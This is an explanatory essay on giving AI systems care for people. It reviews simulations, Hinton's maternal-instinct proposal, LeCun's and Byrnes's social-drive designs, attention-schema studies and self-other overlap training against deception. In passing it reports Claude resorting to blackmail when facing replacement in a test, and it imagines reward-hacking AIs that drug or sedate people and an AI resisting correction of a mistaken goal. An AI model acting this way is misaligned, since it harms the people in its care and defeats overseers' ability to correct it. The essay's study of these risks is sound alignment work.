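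Against a tit-for-tat partner, foresight had the opposite effect. An agent with a parameter of 0.3 cooperated 47.0% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 94.7% when it looked two rounds ahead. Planning made the agent respond more to the later benefits of cooperating, but did not make it care more about its partner.

#### Adjusting the parameter

Albarracin and colleagues propose that an agent should lower its parameter when a partner keeps exploiting it and raise it when the partner reciprocates. The published model doesn't include this adjustment. It would probably prevent the worst losses, because an agent whose parameter had fallen below 0.2 would defect against a defector. Claude Opus 4.6 already plays somewhat like this, returning cooperation and rarely rewarding defection, although nobody has found such a parameter inside it.

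An agent that guards against exploitation by caring only about those who reciprocate will stop caring about people who can't, such as a baby or an unconscious patient. It would need to tell inability from unwillingness, and a clever exploiter would claim to be unable. Two agents could also withdraw their concern from each other by mistake. If one defects by accident and the other lowers its concern in response, the first may take that as hostility and lower its own.

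It might be better to keep the agent's concern as it is and change how the agent acts on it. A mother can love a son who steals from her and still refuse to give him her bank card. But a single number sets both this agent's concern and its generosity. In the mother's place, it would favor handing over the card as long as it valued each point the son gained more than each point it lost.

Another way to protect an agent is *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal results. Suppose an agent's score is its own points minus half the gap between the two players. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so it cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 and defecting 1, so it defects. Without any adjustment, this agent rewards cooperation and can't be exploited for long. However, inequity aversion rewards equality rather than the other player's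 welfare. Two starving agents are as equal as two well-fed ones, and an agent could close a gap by destroying the other's food. Bussmann and colleagues used a related rule as a comparison in their battery test, multiplying the robot's reward by a measure of how equally it and the human had done.

### Must an agent be vulnerable to care?

Albarracin and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Christov-Moore and others, beginning in 2023, which argues that stable care for others depends on an agent having bodily stakes of its own. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues similarly and offers the coupling experiments as support. It suggests that care may arise when an agent includes others in the self it is trying to preserve.

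Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if failing to look after itself makes it less able to do so. Their field agents are vulnerable because a starving agent can't walk to food. But their experiments don't test whether vulnerability is necessary for helping, because every agent had needs, including the ones that let their partners starve. To test this, researchers would have to compare coupled agents that have needs with coupled agents that don't.

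The equation suggests that in such a test, a possessor without *D*(self) would still be rewarded for feeding its partner. It would also share more readily, since only its own hunger made it keep food from a hungry partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated in every round even when Albarracin and colleagues made each agent's own points count against it, so an agent doesn't need a stake of its own to help another.

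A defender of the vulnerability argument could reply that having needs helps an agent understand the needs of others. The possessor learns what hunger looks like from its own hunger, and if it had never been hungry, it would have no examples to train its decoder on. That is a reasonable case for vulnerability as a way to learn cognitive empathy. But a language model can learn about hunger from what people have written, and it isn't obvious that being hungry itself would teach it more.

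Vulnerability also gives an agent a reason to put its own interests ahead of others'. In a test by Anthropic, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. Such conflicts could become more common if developers deliberately build capable systems that must struggle to meet their own needs.

### From small simulations to large models

The networks in Yoshida and Man's experiments have layers of 16 to 64 units, and their agents live in worlds with one partner and one kind of need. The results don't show that a large model which merely understands people will never help them. In the food-sharing environment, helping never benefits an uncoupled agent, so a competent learner will not help. Sanyal says his agent's indifference follows from its design, since without coupling the partner's state cannot affect its choice. He adds that observation might still lead to helping in richer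 systems.

Unlike the cognitive agent, which starts out knowing nothing and learns only from its own reward, a language model has already learned from human text that people tend to feed the hungry. Post-training may also have selected a character who does so, but we can't infer from the simulations whether that character's concern would last.

Adding another's welfare to an agent's reward can lead the agent to help even when it loses something by doing so. The designer still has to decide how much that welfare should count and, when several people are affected, how to combine their interests. Bussmann and colleagues note that an agent could maximise average welfare or focus on whoever is worst off.

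The hardest part of applying this to people is measuring their welfare. In the simulations, the designer supplies a number for each agent's need, and only food improves it. People have no such number, so a real system would have to estimate their welfare from what they say and how they look. It could then increase its reward by reducing the signs of distress without treating the cause. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't do this, because their partners' expressions always reflected their true energy. But a care robot rewarded when its patients look calm could sedate them, or teach them that complaining does no good.

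## Could human-like social drives be built into an AI, and would they make it safe?

A machine that looks after people has to recognise how they are doing and be motivated by it, without a simulator to tell it what they need. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes all want to build in a drive that does this, using living creatures as their model. Hinton names the goal, LeCun also says where in the machine the drive would go, and Byrnes has tried to work out what it consists of in the human brain.

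### Hinton's mothers

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, first called for "maternal instincts" in AI in August 2025. He argued for the idea at a Toronto conference in 2026, BetaKit reported. He thinks superintelligent AI is coming because AI is too useful for people to stop developing, and that we can't expect to keep such a system subordinate like an executive assistant. His example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He therefore thinks developers should make AI systems "care more about us than they do about themselves", and that those systems would then protect us from rogue ones.

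A baby controls its mother because she can't bear to hear it cry. Something in her brain makes her respond to the crying, but Hinton doesn't say what would do this in a machine. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He was still making the comparison in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) noted that researchers had no reliable method for achieving what he proposed.

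### LeCun's fixed module

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches the design of a complete agent. One module predicts the results of possible actions. Another, the *intrinsic cost* module, scores each situation with a single number for discomfort, which rises with pain and hunger and falls with pleasure. A critic learns to predict future discomfort, and the agent chooses actions that should keep that discomfort low.

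Designers would write the agent's basic drives into the intrinsic cost. A legged robot might feel good when it stands up and bad when its battery runs down. LeCun suggests that it could also enjoy praise and human company, feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, and find their pain unpleasant. He wants the module to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent drift toward bad behaviour. (It isn't entirely fixed, since another part of the agent may adjust it to produce different behaviour at different times.)

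LeCun gives more detail than Hinton, because he says what the drive would act on and why it might last. But he describes the social drives in only a few phrases. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that these phrases describe the result we want but not how to program it.

Byrnes tries to fill the gap himself. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, people nearby are feeling joy, the robot is in human company, anyone is praising it, and anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings. The programmers then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module, with pain counting against the total.

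Now suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, and they thank it deliriously for leaving the drips on. It scores 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 for pain, a total of 40 if all the questions have equal weight. It would score lower for helping injured people learn to walk again. That might earn 10 for interaction, 10 for company, 3 for joy and 2 for praise, minus 6 for pain, a total of 19.

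The designers could penalise heroin, but the network will have other faults they don't know about. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people and starts to edit its own films. It discovers that a certain texture makes its score rise sharply, so it plays the film on a loop. It then has a reason to stop anyone from switching the film off. The critic can go wrong in a similar way. An agent that compares thousands of unusual plans and picks the one with the best predicted score will tend to pick one that the critic has overrated.

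The other drives make the problem worse. An agent driven to avoid a flat battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Byrnes argues that treating such an agent well may not be enough to make it a good colleague, even though people who feel hunger and pain make good colleagues when we treat them well. He points out that psychopathic people have these feelings too, and that treating them well doesn't make them kind.

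#### LeCun's best reply

LeCun was proposing a research programme, and every module in his design needs as much work as this one. Human brains show that a solution exists. Byrnes, not LeCun, chose to train the drive on rated video frames, and a more careful designer might measure whether people are still well a year later. A fixed module also has an advantage over concern a model has learned from text, because engineers can test the module separately and correct it while their robots are still too weak to do much harm.

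In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives LeCun credit for having a proposal at all, since most researchers who build such agents don't. But if a team planned to engineer a new intelligent species and had only a few sentences on the social drives that would make it care about people, he would want them to stop all other work until they had solved that problem.

Early testing is the most useful part of the reply, but it will catch some faults more easily than others. Testing a weak robot might reveal the film with the odd texture, but it wouldn't reveal the heroin ward, because a weak robot can't run one.

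### How the brain might do it

Byrnes thinks experience would soon correct any empathy that arose by accident in a learning agent, so he looks for an innate mechanism behind people's lasting concern for each other. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives his best guess at what that mechanism is.

He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and an innate part in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issues rewards and punishments. The innate part can't read what the other part has learned. Everything you know about your sister is stored as unlabelled patterns that formed during your lifetime, so your genes can't contain an instruction to reward you when she is happy. Byrnes thinks evolution got round this in several steps:

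1. Crude innate detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
2. A small learning circuit discovers which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. From then on, just thinking about your sister can switch it on when she is in another country.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes the brain stop attending to its own body. If the cortex represents any feeling at that moment, it will be one that fits the person you are thinking about.
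4. A second learning circuit has learned from your own experience which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and displeasure. It now responds to your sister's apparent feelings instead of yours.
5. The innate part combines the two signals. If you are thinking of another person and the second circuit detects displeasure, that person seems to be suffering. The innate part then punishes you if it has the person down as a friend, and rewards you if it has them down as an enemy.

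The strength of the reaction also depends on how much seems to be at stake. You may feel equally warm toward your boss and your neighbour, but your boss's displeasure will probably affect you more. In simplified form:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × apparent feeling

If a friend's pain counts as −6 and the importance is 0.5, you receive −3. If an enemy is in the same pain, you receive +3. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

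In the two-number model of Millidge's spillover, the agent learned to ignore other people's pain because that pain brought it no penalty. Byrnes's circuit avoids this in two ways. Its second learning circuit updates only while you attend to your own body, so it never learns that your sister's pain isn't yours. And because the innate part delivers a real punishment, the rest of the brain has no error to correct.

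This would be affective empathy, and the circuit needs very little cognitive empathy to produce it. It responds only to what other people seem to feel. You can work out whether your sister can see the moon from where she is standing, but the innate part would not use that information.

The evidence for this is thin. Byrnes is sure of the first two steps and fairly confident about the next two, but he calls the friend-and-enemy circuit speculative, and he can't say where in the brain most of it is. Rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly toward them, as the theory predicts, but Byrnes admits that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He hopes that complete wiring maps of animal and human brains will help settle the question.

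### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that this one circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

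The desire for approval doesn't need a separate mechanism because of when the circuit fires. The innate detectors respond strongly when somebody turns to face you or says hello, which is when they are thinking about you. If they look pleased, they are probably pleased with you. People whose circuit fires mostly in such moments should end up wanting admiration more than they want others to be happy.

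Approval reward also works when nobody else is there. You can imagine a friend's approval and feel a little of the pleasure it would bring, and Byrnes thinks most people do this so often that it becomes pride. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he explains why this could matter for AI. Almost all reward functions in use score only what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying therefore punishes only the lies that are detected, so a capable agent may learn to lie more carefully.

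He contrasts such an agent with himself in a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a button that will vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens he can never meet. If he presses it, his spouse will get a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever know what he did. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him. An AI whose rewards had depended only on what others could observe would not have this reason to refuse.

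To give an AI this kind of reward, its designers would need a reward function that can read its internal representations. Byrnes considers how to do this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The AI could learn about emotions by watching a lot of video, and researchers would then find the emotion concepts in its network and label them. Sofroniew and colleagues have already found such concepts in Claude, though they didn't connect them to a reward. Ordinary software that recognises faces and speech could take the place of the brain's innate detectors. To develop approval reward, the AI would talk with real people, and the developers could choose whose opinion it cared about.

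Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn mainly through reinforcement, as he believes the brain does. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he says language models already behave to some extent as though they had approval reward, because they imitate people who have it. He takes no side on whether that behaviour will last as the models become more powerful.

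### Would a working copy be safe?

Even if Byrnes has the circuit right, copying it wouldn't rule out an AI that forces bliss on people. He expects a powerful AI with only sympathy reward to maximise bliss, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and drugging them. He relies on approval reward to prevent this, because people don't want to live that way and an AI that took pride in respecting their wishes wouldn't force them to.

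An AI that wants admiration could get it by brainwashing people into adoring it. In Byrnes's imaginary dialogue with himself about this problem, a pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might be caught, and that a superintelligence could make plans with no risk of being caught. An optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes concludes that pride could persist in an AI far more powerful than people, but only if it develops in the right way.

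Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In one, Bob's friends admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it to impress them. In the other, Bob loves wine to begin with, so he comes to admire other people who love it and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes fears that an AI that developed in the first way would learn to seem honest, since that is enough to win approval. He prefers the second way, in which an AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire honest inquirers and take pride in being one.

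His favourite plan, a truth-seeking AI that would advise people on how to survive superintelligence, is based on this idea. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. One reason for doubt is that nobody knows how strong each drive should be. Sympathy must be strong enough to have some effect without overwhelming the other drives, and the right strength might change as the AI became more capable.

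### Who counts as one of us

Mothers aren't impartial. A mother will want the last seat in a lifeboat for her own child, and an AI with maternal feelings toward its owners might similarly favor them over everyone else.

Byrnes's circuit can favor some people over others, and it also rewards the suffering of enemies. People can also talk themselves into wrongly denying someone sympathy. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, by Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, describes how hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human. Byrnes adds that sympathy itself gives people a motive to do this, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant and it's tempting to decide that the friend deserves it or is really doing fine.

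He would leave schadenfreude and provocation out of an AI. That should remove the spite, but the AI could still be indifferent to people it didn't notice, didn't recognise as people or thought unimportant. An AI that decides insurance claims from a spreadsheet sees no faces and hears no voices, so its concern depends on whether it has learned to connect a row of data with, for example, a woman whose roof has fallen in. It could also make the opposite mistake of treating teddy bears as people and spend money on their welfare.

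The friend-or-enemy switch may be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose. If more than one mechanism is involved, designers can't be sure which part to remove.

Someone also has to decide how far the AI's concern should extend. Byrnes is inclined to have it care directly about people and treat animals well only to the extent that people want this. Anyone who thinks animals matter for their own sake would call this a built-in bias.

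### Being looked after

Hinton wrote on one of his slides that a maternal AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A good mother also sets limits, such as deciding when her child goes to bed and taking away the scissors. Children put up with this because they will grow up, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence.

Byrnes says sympathy reward gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to step in when someone is struggling even if the struggle matters to them. It can also lead us to give people what we would want in their place. We mostly hold back because of approval reward, since our friends would be angry if they found out. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observes that most people think we should help in some other way if the people we're helping really dislike what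 we're doing. Byrnes doesn't expect a machine without approval reward to share this intuition.

Hinton could answer that good mothers want their children to become independent, and that an overprotective AI is much better than one that kills us. Both points are fair, but respecting people's choices is different from wanting them to be happy, and the two conflict whenever someone makes a choice that is bad for them. A designer would have to build in both and decide which takes priority.

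### The case for compassion

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that sharing other people's feelings makes us worse at helping them. Suppose a nurse has one patient screaming over a broken finger and another quietly bleeding to death. If the nurse shares their distress, she will go to the one who is screaming. Bloom recommends compassion, by which he means wanting people to be well without having to feel their pain. Byrnes agrees that sympathy can help one person while harming another, or bring relief now but lead to something worse later.

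An AI that shares others' distress also has a reason to look away from it. People look away too, and Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why we ever stop to help. Part of his answer is that we like to see ourselves as compassionate.

A designer could instead have the AI estimate the welfare of everyone in its care and score the total, whether or not it was attending to them, so that it would gain nothing by looking away. In Yoshida and Man's affective condition, a partner's hunger likewise counted against an agent even when the agent couldn't see it.

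Compassion of this kind still counts as affective empathy in the sense used here, because another's distress changes what the AI is motivated to do. But it leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In Byrnes's account, the brain detects suffering by briefly treating another person's feelings as its own. An AI that didn't do this would have to estimate people's welfare another way, and it might learn to manipulate that estimate too.

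### Would an AI keep the drive?

A very capable AI might be able to rewrite its own code, including whatever makes it care about people. Hinton answers that a caring mother would refuse a pill that ended her love for her baby, because she would think of what would happen to the baby. He hopes that an AI that cared about people would refuse to remove that care for the same reason.

This argument is good, but it applies to any goal. In Byrnes's general version, an agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep that goal, because losing it would make a cure less likely. An AI that had mistakenly become attached to the look of smiling faces would protect that attachment just as firmly, and might resist engineers who tried to correct it.

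The argument may also be weaker for an AI with human-like drives than for a single-minded one. Byrnes thinks our opinions of our own desires come mostly from approval reward, so we want to have whatever desires the people we admire would respect. That gives us no particular reason to keep our current desires, and we are often proud of having changed. An AI built this way might conclude, on reflection, that its tenderness toward humans was childish. LeCun's immutable module would prevent it from acting on that conclusion, unless it found a way to alter the module or built a successor without one.

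After months of broken sleep, a mother might also gladly take a different pill, one that stopped the crying from distressing her, while still intending to feed the baby. An AI could similarly switch off its sympathy reward while still intending to look after us. But on Byrnes's theory, a desire lasts only as long as rewards keep confirming it. With the reward off, the AI would gradually learn that nothing bad happened to it when it ignored us, and it would stop caring without ever having chosen to.

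## Do agents that model themselves and others cooperate better?

Hinton, LeCun and Byrnes would all give a machine a motive to care about people. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks today's machines also lack a model of their own minds. He expects a machine with such a model to understand other minds better and so cooperate more. Researchers have tested part of this idea on small networks.

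### The attention schema

When you reach for a cup in the dark, your brain relies on a rough model of where your arm is. Graziano's *attention schema theory* holds that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, the process that lets some information influence behaviour more than the rest. This attention schema helps the brain predict and control what it attends to, but it leaves out the neurons and their signals. Graziano thinks this is why people describe awareness as private and non-physical, when they only have a sketchy description of a mechanism.

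The networks behind language models have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a system that also had a model of this mechanism, called an attention schema, might count as conscious under Graziano's theory. If you asked it what it was, it might say that it had a mind focused on your words, and it would be reporting its schema accurately.

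*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates attention schema theory's claim that a schema helps a system control its attention from its claim that the schema explains why people say they are aware of things. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second. Graziano also claims that the brain uses the same machinery to model other people's attention. If so, agents that model their own attention should cooperate better. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the agents are conscious.

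### Would an unconscious machine be a sociopath?

In January 2023, Graziano argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI systems without consciousness will be sociopaths. Futurism quotes him as writing that consciousness is one of our evolved tools for prosocial behaviour, and that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". He proposed a reverse Turing test, in which a computer must tell whether it is talking to a human or another computer. In a later interview, summarised in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he still thought developers were building sociopathic machines and that conscious AI was the safer choice.

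The difficulty is that human sociopaths are conscious. A pickpocket knows that he and his victim both have minds, and he is very good at telling what the victim is paying attention to. He would also do well on the reverse Turing test, which measures cognitive empathy at most.

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed their hungry partners without anything like an attention schema, because the partner's hunger counted in their reward. This counts against a reply Graziano could make, that consciousness is necessary for prosocial behaviour but not sufficient. Nobody has tested whether a machine needs consciousness to care about others in a fuller sense, if that is what he means.

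### Ghosts and mazes

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five designs for agents that play games in teams. The simplest had only an attention module. The other four added a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and so can track how something changes. In three of these, the recurrent network came before, after or alongside the attention module. In the fifth design, the attention schema, the recurrent network learned to predict the attention module's output and could switch off parts of the agent's attention.

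In GhostRun, each agent sees only part of a grid, and the team loses a point at every step for each ghost in view. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a 13-by-13 maze and share the reward. The schema design did best in both games, but Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe its advantage over the other designs as "marginal".

The games also don't show that the schema helped agents understand each other. In GhostRun, an agent can improve the team's score just by keeping ghosts out of its own view, so the schema may have helped only by improving each agent's control of its own attention. Liu and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the schema represents other agents' attention at all. A later paper, *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025), uses a schema only to control attention and doesn't test cooperation.

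### Reading a partner's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested the social claim more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, using an adapted version of Liu's schema. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, and recorded each network's attention as it did so. They scrambled a copy of each recording, and a second network, also trained on pictures, had to learn to tell the genuine recordings from the scrambled ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

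| | The observed network has a schema | The observed network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| The judging network has a schema | 80.87% | 54.58% |
| The judging network has no schema | 70.61% | 52.78% |

A schema improved a network's judgments of another network by about 10 percentage points when the other network also had one, and by less than 2 points when it didn't. Giving the schema to the network being judged improved those judgments by 18 to 26 points. So the schema mainly made networks easier for others to judge.

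The larger effect may have a simpler explanation. The schema networks could set parts of their attention to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention after this step. The control networks could not do this. Scrambling may be easier to detect in a recording with many zeros, whether or not the network has learned to predict itself. Testing this would require a control network that could set parts of its attention to zero but never had to predict it.

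#### Colouring a picture together

In another experiment, two networks coloured the same picture. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing what the other was about to choose. They earned a joint reward for newly coloured pixels and lost much of it if they picked the same ones:

reward = 0.5 × new pixels ÷ (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

If the networks colour ten new pixels with no overlap, the reward is 5. A single overlapping pixel reduces it to about 1.9, so each network does better if it can predict where its partner will colour next.

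| Pair | Average reward | Average overlap per image, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a schema | 2.04 | 54.51 |
| One has a schema | 1.91 | 54.89 |
| Neither has a schema | 1.76 | 57.79 |

Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 16% more than pairs in which neither did, and they overlapped about 6% less. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made its owner more predictable, which let the other network colour freely. But a partner that colours only a few pixels is easy to avoid even if it is unpredictable.

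The schema also makes a network bigger, which might be enough to improve its play. But Farrell and colleagues found that schemas didn't significantly improve how well networks sorted pictures or learned a second sorting task. That makes a general benefit from size less likely, though they didn't run the same check on the colouring game.

Even if the schema was responsible, the experiment measured how well the networks coordinated, not how willing they were to help. Both networks received the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Two people carrying a safe downstairs also need to predict each other's movements, and they may do it well without caring about each other.

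### Networks that learn to predict themselves

Why would modelling yourself make you easier for others to predict? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggest that a network with this task learns to make itself simpler. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, label small photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to predict their own activations. The training penalty for these networks had two parts:

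penalty = error on the main task + weight × (predicted activations − actual activations)²

A network can reduce the second part by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose one activation varies between 0 and 10. If training narrows this range to between 4 and 5, a constant guess of 4.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, even though the network has barely learned anything about itself.

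The researchers measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. They used the first measure because a network with many weights near zero makes little use of some of its inputs. Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks, and emphasizing it more in training usually lowered them further. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews. When training emphasized self-prediction too much, the smallest networks on the digit task failed to learn their main task.

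Premakumar and colleagues propose that networks that model themselves should also be easier for other agents to predict, but they didn't test this. A network can become simpler inside while its answers stay almost the same, and an agent that sees only the answers would then find it no easier to predict. A predictable agent also isn't necessarily cooperative, since one that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is very easy to predict.

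They also report that Liu's schema "greatly improves performance" in cooperative settings, which is a much stronger description than Liu's own. AE Studio, a company that promotes research on prosocial AI, funded both this study and the colouring experiment. AE Studio's *What's Consciousness?* says that the company's collaboration with Graziano led in part to the essay on sociopathic AI. The company's involvement is a reason to want other laboratories to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

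### Mirror neurons and the Frog and Toad game

Researchers discovered mirror neurons in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. These cells respond both to an animal's own actions and to those of others, and many think they contribute to empathy. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for something similar in small neural networks trained on a game called Frog and Toad.

The two characters travel along a strip of ground and lose energy on rough patches. A character with no energy gets stuck, and because the scene moves on only when both advance, the other soon gets stuck too. On each turn, a character can hop forward, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap five spaces, or help. A character that helps loses one unit of energy and gives its partner two.

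Wyrick looked for neurons that became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. Each neuron's score is the lower of its two average changes in activation, and the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score across the whole network. One neuron's activation rose by 0.052 for Frog and 0.037 for Toad, so it scored 0.037. Another's rose by 0.054 for Toad but fell by 0.008 for Frog, so it scored −0.008 and was not a mirror neuron.

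Wyrick measured the index at more than 3,500 points during the training of 50 network designs. It was highest in small networks that had just become competent at the game, and fell as they improved. Wyrick argues that a network with too much capacity can memorise each case separately, while one of the right size has to reuse neurons for both characters. This is close to Millidge's argument that a compact world model will represent your pain and mine alike. The later decline is closer to what Byrnes would expect, since further learning seems to have separated the representations of the two characters. But the networks Wyrick lists as scoring low on the index were also worse at the game, so capacity may not be the whole explanation.

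Wyrick thinks mirroring also depends on two features of the game. The characters need each other, and the game marks them identically when both are in distress, so the network can't distinguish its own character from the other. The reported comparisons vary the network's design and stage of training, so they don't isolate the effect of either feature.

#### Did mirroring make the network help?

In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, four mirror neurons fed strongly into a unit whose only strong positive connection was to leaping. A leap gets Frog past rough ground but doesn't help Toad, so this response is closer to personal distress than to empathic concern.

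Two other units promoted helping. One took its positive input only from neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress. The other took input from both these neurons and the mirror neurons, and Wyrick describes it as a basis for affective empathy. But its connections from the Toad neurons were stronger in total (0.117) than those from the mirror neurons (0.084). This second unit's activity also more than tripled when Toad was in distress and barely changed when Frog was. It therefore looks more like a detector of Toad's distress than a sign that the network treated that distress as its own.

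The networks learned to help by matching labels from a hand-written function, which had marked the best move in about six million game positions, not out of any concern for Toad. Since a stranded Toad also holds up Frog, helping was often in Frog's interest. Wyrick traced activations and connections but reports no experiment that switched off the mirror neurons to see whether the network still helped. So the study found mirroring in networks that had learned to help, but didn't show that the mirroring caused the helping. Training for self-other overlap increases this kind of similarity on purpose.

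### Telling an agent from a falling apple

Wyrick's networks received a code that marked where the other player was. In the real world, a machine would first have to work out which things around it are agents. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) ask in *Artificial Empathy* how it could know that an apple didn't want to fall off the table, and propose that it use itself as a template. If it can predict something's movements by supposing that an agent somewhat like itself chose them, that thing is probably an agent.

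They tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. One agent learned to collect food, and another learned to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started with the food collector's network and watched the second agent alongside a decoy that moved at random. The researchers didn't tell the system which was which or what the agent's goal was.

For each move, the system estimated how much an agent would value each possible action and used these values to predict what would happen next. Training adjusted the network when the prediction was wrong, but penalized moving too far from the template. Another penalty discouraged favoring several actions at once.

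The researchers then had the system play the edge game itself. Averaged over five runs, it did far better after 35 episodes than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. It must therefore have learned from the agent's purposeful movements despite the decoy. But Kuhn and colleagues report no comparison with a system that started without the template, so we can't tell how much the template contributed. They also note that they chose a template very similar to the agent the system had to recognise, and that they tested only one decoy on a fully visible grid.

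A method like this could eventually help with a problem in Byrnes's proposal, that an AI may fail to notice people who have no face or voice in its data, but it would not make the AI care about them. Kuhn and colleagues call their task "purely epistemic" because it only involves working out what is an agent and what it is trying to do. The system copied the other agent's goal and went to the edge itself, which is different from helping the other agent get there.

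Some researchers hope a future system will combine its own policy with those of the agents around it. Such a system could understand the other agents' goals perfectly and give those goals zero weight, like the agents in Yoshida and Man's experiment that saw a partner's hunger and ignored it.

### When interests conflict

Suppose two AI agents negotiate the sale of a van. The seller would accept as little as $4,000 and the buyer would pay up to $6,000, so any price in between benefits both. If neither agent can tell what the other would accept, both may hold out too long and lose the sale. Modelling each other better helps them avoid this, much as it helps two networks avoid colouring the same pixels. But if only the buyer's agent can read the other, it can offer $4,001 and keep almost the whole gain. The seller would do better with an agent that was harder to read, and Farrell and colleagues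 acknowledge that being easily understood is probably a disadvantage in competition.

An agent that returns cooperation can benefit from being easy to read. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a selfish player who recognises a tit-for-tat partner earns 30 points by always cooperating and only 14 by always defecting. It therefore has a good reason to cooperate, at least until the last round, when defecting would bring its total to 32. If it recognises a partner who cooperates no matter what, it earns the most, 50 points, by defecting every time. The same skill at reading others leads it to cooperate with the first partner and exploit the second.

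A small change to the colouring game would test whether self-modelling helps with this. Each network could score points only for pixels it coloured before its partner did, which would give it a reason to colour its partner's part of the picture. A network that could predict its partner could then leave that part alone or colour it first, and the researchers could count how often it did each.

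## Does training a model to represent itself and others alike make it honest?

Wyrick's mirror neurons formed without anyone deliberately training for them. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce that kind of similarity on purpose in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, to make AI systems less deceptive. They work at AE Studio, the company that also funded the research on self-modelling. Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, trains a model to have similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others in similar situations.

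### Kidney donors and prisoners

The idea comes from brain research. If your brain responds to a stranger's pain much as it does to your own, you may be more inclined to help the stranger. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) scanned 29 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 28 similar people who hadn't. Each participant felt painful pressure on a thumbnail and watched a stranger experience the same.

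The researchers trained a program to tell painful moments from painless ones in a person's brain scans, using only the person's own pain. They then tested it on scans taken while that person watched the stranger, and also did the reverse. In several brain areas involved in pain and distress, the program transferred better in donors than in controls, so the donors' responses to the two kinds of pain were more alike. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, this difference between the groups disappeared for pain but remained for the fear of upcoming pain. Most people can apparently produce the overlap for pain when asked, while donors produce it without being asked.

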